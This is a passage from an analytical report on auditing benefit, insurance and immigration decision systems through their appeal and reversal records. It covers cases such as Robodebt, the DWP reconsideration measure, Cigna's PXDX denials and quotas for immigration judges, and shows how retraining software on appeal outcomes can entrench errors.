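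The tribunal's overall statistics would not have revealed the problem either. It made about 13,000 decisions a year, so even if all 424 cases had fallen in a single year, they would have been only 3% of the total. There was about one case for every 900 people from whom the scheme wrongly took money. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to get access to the rulings and sort them by reason.

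The government did have access to the tribunal's decisions, but the manager of its appeals branch told the Commission that a branch of 400 people couldn't read them all. Shared equally, the 13,000 decisions a year come to about 33 per person, although the staff had other work. The manager also hadn't read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

The department had reason to appeal at least one of these cases if it thought the tribunal was wrong, and to stop averaging if it thought the tribunal was right, but it did neither. Legal fees might explain why it let any single case go, since most debts were small by comparison, but not why it did so hundreds of times while continuing to issue the same kind of debt. An auditor could reasonably have inferred that the department wanted to keep the scheme going without a public ruling on it. Finding out who knew that the scheme was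 unlawful required internal documents and witnesses.

### The UK's 80% measure

In Britain, most people who disagree with a benefit decision must ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider it before they can go to a tribunal. In May 2017 the department answered a freedom of information request about how it monitored this stage. One measure it listed was that 80% of original decisions "are to be upheld".

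Disability Rights UK's *DWP has 80% targets for refusing benefit reconsiderations* (2017) called the 80% figure a target for refusing people and pointed out that DWP had exceeded it, refusing 87.5% of requests in the year to March 2017. Ministers told Parliament that the department had set no such target (Mordaunt, 2017, *Social Security Benefits*) and described the figure as an internal measurement that helped to show where first decisions might be falling short (Newton, 2017, *Social Security Benefits*).

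Reconsideration looked ineffective before the disclosure. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by a law reform charity, notes that between 2015 and 2017 the department rarely changed more than 15% of the work capability decisions it was asked to reconsider. By contrast, a post on the disability charity Scope's forum, *The DWP have as good as admitted that mandatory reconsiderations are a sham*, puts the success rate at 63% for claimants who were refused at this stage and went on to a tribunal.

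This gap doesn't prove that staff refused people to meet a target. Claimants who persist may have stronger cases, and tribunals often rely on oral evidence when they reverse a PIP decision. The size of the overshoot is also some evidence against the target explanation. Out of 1,000 requests, staff could have changed 200 decisions and still met an 80% target, but they changed only 125. Something else, such as a habit of trusting the original assessment, must explain why they didn't change the other 75.

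Monthly figures for each team would be a better test. If staff were working to a target, teams that had changed many decisions early in a reporting period should have become stricter towards its end, and many teams should have finished just above 80%. Neither pattern should appear if staff never considered the measure.

Even as a quality check, the measure was seriously flawed. A high share of upheld decisions could mean that the first decisions were good or that nobody reviewed them properly, and a team that refused every request without reading it would have scored 100%.

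The appeal record can't be scored in this case because the disclosure didn't settle what the rule was. The department's answer and the ministers' statements can both be true if managers tracked the figure and staff never heard of it, but only internal instructions or interviews could confirm that.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Outsiders had no appeal figures for PXDX, the Cigna system whose denials company doctors signed in batches, before ProPublica described it. Representative McMorris Rodgers had to use figures from Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, where members appealed about one in five denied requests for approval before treatment. PXDX handles bills for care patients have already received, typically for a few hundred dollars, so fewer people would bother to appeal.

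Cigna expected appeals of 5% of its PXDX denials. Its doctors issued over 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, which at that rate would lead to about 15,000 appeals. If every appeal succeeded, the other 285,000 denials would still stand, and the share of all denials that were wrong could be anything from 5% to 100%. The true appeal rate may have been lower. PBS's Rogin reports that customers appealed about 0.2% of insurers' 49 million denials in 2021, the same rate the plaintiffs allege in the lawsuit over naviHealth.

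One of the few who persisted was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and upheld the refusal on appeal because his records showed no previous deficiency. That reason makes little sense, since a patient can hardly document a deficiency without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. But a single case can't show how many other patients Cigna refused for equally bad reasons.

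Claims data would have revealed more than appeals. Before Cigna added the nerve test mentioned earlier to the PXDX list, it paid every claim for the test without review. Afterwards it paid only for certain diagnoses. An employer with access to its own plan's claims could have seen payments for the other diagnoses stop at about the same time, which would have been strong evidence of a fixed rule.

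Each denial letter carried a doctor's name, and three doctors issued roughly 264,000 of the 300,000 denials. According to ProPublica, one doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, or about one every ten seconds over 20 eight-hour days. A regulator who counted the letters each doctor signed could have ruled out careful individual review without seeing any internal documents.

None of this shows whether the refused tests were necessary. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) admits using PXDX to help pay for common, low-cost services and to decide whether some of them were medically necessary, but denies that PXDX is an "algorithm".

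The lawsuit may produce better evidence. A judge let part of it go ahead in March 2025 (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides had agreed to a schedule, running to March 2027, for arguing whether the plaintiffs can represent other members (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). The most useful documents for establishing Cigna's motive would be any in which it estimated how many of the denied claims were valid.

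### Which signals worked

| System | Reversal rate on its own | Most useful evidence | What it would have identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE in New York | Unremarkable (about 40%) | Sudden fall in releases, even for people rated low risk | The tool change and probably a wider policy |
| MiDAS | Alarming (92% not affirmed) | The same calculation behind most reversals | Faulty wage averaging |
| Robodebt | Hidden in the tribunal's totals | The same objection in many private rulings | Unlawful income averaging |
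| DWP reconsideration | High at the tribunal (63%), but ambiguous | None that outsiders could see | Nothing definite |
| Cigna | Unpublished | Payments stopping by diagnosis, and denials per doctor | A fixed rule with little or no review, but not its motive |

A sudden change coinciding with a software release was the strongest signal, because most innocent explanations, such as a decline in the merit of claims, develop slowly. To use this signal, an auditor needs dated first decisions and the date of each release, which ordinary appeal statistics don't include.

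Near-uniform outcomes show that a system is following a rule, but not that the rule is a bad one. Some Massachusetts insurers almost always refuse to pay separately for a blood draw, for ordinary billing reasons. ICE's uniform decisions to detain people were much more suspicious because its own tool rated some of those people as low risk. An auditor should therefore look for a measure of merit that the system produces and check whether that measure still affects the decision.

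Reversals on the same record were the most useful for explaining what had gone wrong in Michigan and Australia. New evidence usually leads to a reversal, but in Michigan the agency reversed the finding unless someone supplied new evidence. A tribunal that rejects a calculation as unlawful doesn't need new evidence either. PIP tribunals also reverse many decisions on substantially the same facts, but DWP's table doesn't show whether they keep finding the same mistake. If most of those reversals corrected one recurring error, they would be much better evidence of a fault in the system than the same number of unrelated disagreements.

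The appeal records were uninformative for different reasons, so no single reform would have fixed them all. Michigan needed to notify people properly, and Australia needed to publish its rulings. Publishing Cigna's appeals would have helped less, because few people would spend seven months disputing a $350 bill. Only reviewing a random sample of Cigna's denials would have shown how many were wrong.

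### The systems that never caused a scandal

These five cases give some idea of how often the method flags a bad system, but they can't show how often it would flag a sound one, because people investigated all five after something seemed to have gone wrong. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 systems are bad, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the bad ones, or 40 systems. If it also appears in 10% of the 950 sound systems, it wrongly flags 95, and most of the flagged systems are sound. If it appears in only 1% of them, it wrongly flags about 10, and four out of five flagged systems are bad.

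They probably make the 80% look too high as well. The New York policy came to light because ICE's data showed a sharp fall in releases. An office that had always detained nearly everyone would have shown no fall, and a lawsuit against it would have been harder to win. Hindsight adds to the problem, because the relevant statistic is easier to pick out once we know the rule.

A fair test would start with systems chosen before anyone knows whether they are sound. The inspector general's random sample of Medicare Advantage denials comes close. It showed that the reversal rate greatly overstated the share of denials that were wrong. SSA's random checks of judges' approvals could serve the same purpose for wrongful approvals. Auditors could study the public records of several such programmes and write down which explanation they favour and what error rate they expect before seeing the results of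 the checks.

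## How decision makers change once their reversals are counted

Once an agency judges its staff by how often reviewers reverse their decisions, the staff have a reason to avoid reversals. They can do this by deciding more accurately, but some other ways of avoiding reversals leave claimants worse off.

### Why the threat of appeal can improve decisions

In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) presents the optimistic view that the threat of appeal can move decisions closer to the correct one. Suppose the correct award in a dispute is $10,000, an appeal costs each side $1,000, and the appeal court always sets the correct award. A claimant who gets less than $9,000 gains by appealing. An official who would prefer to award $6,000 foresees this and awards $9,000, so nobody appeals.

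If an appeal costs $3,000 instead, the official awards $7,000. The error is three times as large, but still nobody appeals. In this model, a lack of appeals shows only that the errors are too small to be worth contesting. Extra levels of appeal can make the error larger, because a first decision can differ from what the highest court wants by as much as the combined cost of all the appeals.

Appeals do occur in a version of the model where officials can't be sure who will appeal. The threat of appeal also constrains officials less where only one side can appeal, as in US Social Security cases. In the example, an official who wanted to award $14,000 would do so, because the claimant wouldn't appeal.

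Shavell argues that appeals have an advantage over random checks because the people affected know which decisions are bad, so reviewers don't waste time on good ones. But this depends on people being able to recognise a bad decision and contest it. Many of the people Michigan accused of fraud by computer never received a proper notice.

### How an unbiased judge comes to favour the stronger side

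Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, reaches a less comfortable conclusion. The model works like this:

1. A judge has to decide between a plaintiff and a defendant, and isn't certain who is right. The judge favours neither side and agrees with the appeal court about the law.
2. The judge gains something whenever a case ends correctly, even if the appeal court had to correct it, and loses something whenever the appeal court reverses the decision.
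3. The loser chooses how much work to put into an appeal. If the decision was wrong, more work makes it more likely that the loser can prove it.
4. That work is cheaper for the side with more resources, so the stronger side finds more of the errors made against it.
5. The appeal court reverses when it sees proof of an error, and otherwise lets a close decision stand.

Suppose the judge has 100 similar cases in which the plaintiff, the weaker side, has a 52% chance of being right. With invented costs for the two sides' work, the model gives these results:

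| | Judge rules for the plaintiff | Judge rules for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 48 | 52 |
| Chance that the loser proves an error | 40% | 13% |
| Reversals | 19 | 7 |
| Errors that stand | 29 | 45 |
| Cases that end correctly | 71 | 55 |

A judge who cared only about correct outcomes would rule for the plaintiff. But if the judge counts each correct outcome as one point and each reversal as minus two, ruling for the plaintiff scores 71 − 38 = 33 and ruling for the defendant scores 55 − 14 = 41. The judge therefore rules for the defendant, which cuts the reversal rate from 19% to 7% but raises the number of uncorrected errors by more than half.

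The direction of the bias depends on how much the judge dislikes reversals. If the judge dislikes a reversal less than they value a correct outcome, they lean towards the weaker side, because the stronger side can be relied on to expose a mistake. If the judge gives the two equal weight, they are impartial.

In the model, a judge who strongly dislikes reversals also works harder on a case than one who faces no appeals, provided that investigating it gives reliable answers. The bias affects only close cases, so the benefit of the extra effort could outweigh it. A low reversal rate doesn't show which effect is larger, so an auditor should check whether stronger parties win more of the close cases than independent reviewers think they should.

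In benefit systems, where only the claimant can appeal, officials who want to avoid reversals have a reason to approve the people most likely to appeal. This complicates the earlier test for cost saving, which looked for a stricter standard where appeals are rare, because these officials could produce that pattern without caring about money. Officials trying to save money should be distinguishable by being strictest with expensive claims, since a reversal counts the same whether the claim is for $500 or $50,000.

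### The 2018 rules for immigration judges

In October 2018, EOIR, the part of the US Justice Department that runs the immigration courts, began rating judges under a performance plan with numerical targets. For a satisfactory rating, judges had to complete 700 cases a year, keep their remand rate below 15%, and meet at least half of the deadlines that applied to them. Judges who completed fewer than 560 cases or had a remand rate above 20% were rated unsatisfactory.

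In *How the Trump Administration's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging*, Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues studied 335 judges who heard cases before and after the quota policy. They matched each later decision with the same judge's earlier decisions in the same place, in cases with the same recorded characteristics, such as nationality and whether the immigrant had a lawyer.

| | Year before | Year after | Increase among matched cases |
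|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings that ended in a removal order because the immigrant was absent | 13.4% | 18.3% | About 1 point |
| Cases decided on the merits that ended in a removal order | 30.7% | 38.8% | 2.2 points |

Most of the overall increase disappears when similar cases are compared, so that part probably came from changes in the caseload. The remaining increase was larger among judges registered as Democrats (1.6 points for absences and 3.6 on the merits), while Republican judges showed no statistically significant change. Blasingame and colleagues had expected this, because judges who already ordered many removals had less reason to change.

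Orders against absent immigrants help a judge meet both targets, because they finish a case quickly and carry little risk of a remand, since the immigrant can't appeal them directly. Immigrants without lawyers became 2 percentage points more likely to receive such an order. That fits Hübert's model, since the government has its own lawyers and can appeal too. But a judge trying only to finish more cases might do the same.

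The study can't separate the effects of the two targets, but the case quota seems to have been harder to meet. NAIJ's *Immigration Judges Quotas and Deadlines Data Analysis FY 2019*, from the judges' association, reports that 83% of judges stayed under the remand limit in the first year, while 63% completed fewer than 700 cases. Only two of 380 judges met every requirement. The remand limit could still have affected rulings, because some judges may have stayed under it by changing their decisions.

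Hausman, Ho and colleagues (2022) studied the same courts in *Executive Control of Agency Adjudication* but did not try to measure the effect of these rules, because they saw no credible way to do it. They found that binding rulings by the Attorney General, including one that made asylum harder to get for victims of gang and domestic violence, had led judges to order more removals. The Attorney General was already praising his rulings in September 2018, so a comparison of the years before and after October could confuse their effect with that of the quotas. Blasingame and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing only the two months on either side of the change, and they found that removal orders rose in that comparison too.

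The government withdrew the rules in October 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges on how many cases*. In September 2025, EOIR introduced new targets for whole courts rather than individual judges.

### The veterans' board and its accuracy rate

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides veterans' appeals over their benefits. Veterans who lose there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. To reduce the number of cases the court sent back, the Board had staff lawyers check a random 5–10% of its draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the Board judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision.

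Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been equally good apart from any effect of the review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues compared them in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019), using nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board.

The Board reported accuracy rates of 91% to 95% to Congress and the public, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). The court reversed or remanded about three-quarters of the decisions that reviewers had passed as error-free and veterans then appealed.

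Selection alone could explain that gap, since veterans may have appealed mainly the few bad decisions that the reviewers missed. But *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR article by two of the researchers, reports that the Board's reviewers found inadequate reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. Selection can't explain a disagreement about the same cases, so the reviewers must have applied a more lenient standard or missed many of the flaws.

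According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), reviewers count only errors that the Board considers "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. In fiscal year 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the Board's newer appeals process, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against a goal of 92%. The court was sending back, in whole or in part, about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed.

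The Board replies that most remands concern the adequacy of its explanations, which is subjective, and that the court rarely reverses the result. This is reasonable, because a badly explained denial may still be correct. But a veteran whose case is remanded has to wait for a new decision either way, and the accuracy rate doesn't show how often that happens.

Ho and colleagues think the review failed largely because of its design. The same team had to find errors and produce the accuracy rate, so every extra error it found made the Board look worse. The team flagged so few drafts that correcting all of them probably wouldn't have reduced remands much. Judges could also ignore the reviewers' advice, and GAO found that the Board didn't track whether they followed it.

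The accuracy rate also did not reflect a large increase in workload. The Board decided 62% more cases in 2018 than in 2017 and still reported 94% accuracy. One of its judges told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed."

### Lowering the rate without deciding better

An agency that wants fewer reversals has several options besides making better decisions. Each tends to leave a trace in the records:

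| What the agency does | Trace in the data |
|---|---|
| Makes better first decisions | Independent reviewers find fewer wrongful denials in a random sample, including among people who never appeal |
| Makes appeals more expensive or difficult | Appeals fall soon after the change, but first decisions stay the same |
| Concedes strong appeals before the hearing | More appeals end without a hearing, and the total number of changed decisions doesn't fall |
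| Approves people who are likely to appeal | Approval rates rise for people with representatives, but not for others with similar claims |
| Relabels outcomes | One category shrinks as another grows in the same month, with no change in what claimants receive |
| Ends more cases in ways that nobody can appeal | A larger share of cases end in dismissals or orders against absent people |

Making appeals more expensive can reduce the number of reversals but raise the share of appeals that succeed, so an auditor should track reversals both as a share of appeals and as a share of all first decisions. If appealing a PIP decision cost more, the government's 3% figure for all first decisions would probably fall, while the 65% figure for appeals might rise.

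An agency can also limit which appeals its reviewers hear. AILA, an association of immigration lawyers, describes a February 2026 regulation that requires the Board of Immigration Appeals to dismiss an appeal unless most of its permanent members agree within ten days to hear it. If dismissed appeals count as decided, the rule would push the reversal rate towards zero without any judge deciding a case differently.

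An agency that runs the first stage of appeal itself can avoid reversals there by upholding more of its own denials. Critics feared that the UK's 80% measure for reconsiderations would encourage this. If an agency does this, an outside tribunal should start reversing a larger share of the denials that reach it, unless the extra refusals make people give up on appealing.

### Software that learns from appeals

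A program can also change in response to reversals if its developers retrain it on the results of appeals. The natural approach is to treat a reversed denial as a mistake and every other denial as correct, including the ones that people didn't appeal, which nobody has checked.

Suppose a program refuses a certain type of claim from two groups, and 80% of these claims are valid in each group. In group A, 70% of refused claimants appeal, perhaps because many have representatives, compared with only 10% in group B. For simplicity, suppose people with valid and invalid claims are equally likely to appeal, and the reviewer is always right. After retraining, the program approves a type of claim if it estimates that more than half are valid.

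| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid claims among them | 800 | 800 |
| Appeals | 700 | 100 |
| Reversals | 560 | 80 |
| Share of claims the program learns to treat as valid | 56% | 8% |
| Decision after retraining | Approve | Refuse |
| Valid claims still refused after appeals the next year | 0 | 720 |

If the next year's claims are similar, total reversals fall from 640 to 80, but group B's results don't change. The program gets the same 80 corrections from group B each year, estimates again that only 8% of the group's claims are valid, and keeps refusing them. This can happen even if the program's data don't record which group a claimant belongs to, as long as they include something that differs between the groups, such as a postcode.

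At Michigan's unemployment agency, about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed turned out to be wrong. A program trained to treat those findings as correct would have learned from about 44,000 wrongful accusations.

The developers could instead leave out the claims that nobody appealed. In the example, the program would then correctly estimate that 80% of claims are valid in both groups, but only because the people who appealed were typical. Suppose only 20% of the 900 unappealed claims in group B were valid. The appeal record would be the same, with 100 appeals and 80 reversals, but only 260 of the 1,000 claims would be valid. The program would approve all 1,000, including the 740 it should refuse.

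Reviewing a random sample of group B's unappealed claims would distinguish the two situations. Giving group B's appeals seven times as much weight to make up for their smaller number would not, because the people who appealed would still represent those who didn't.

The developers should add the results of such a sample to the training data each time they retrain the program. The sample should also include approvals. Once the program approves everyone in group A, it wrongly approves 200 claims a year, and none of those claimants has a reason to appeal.
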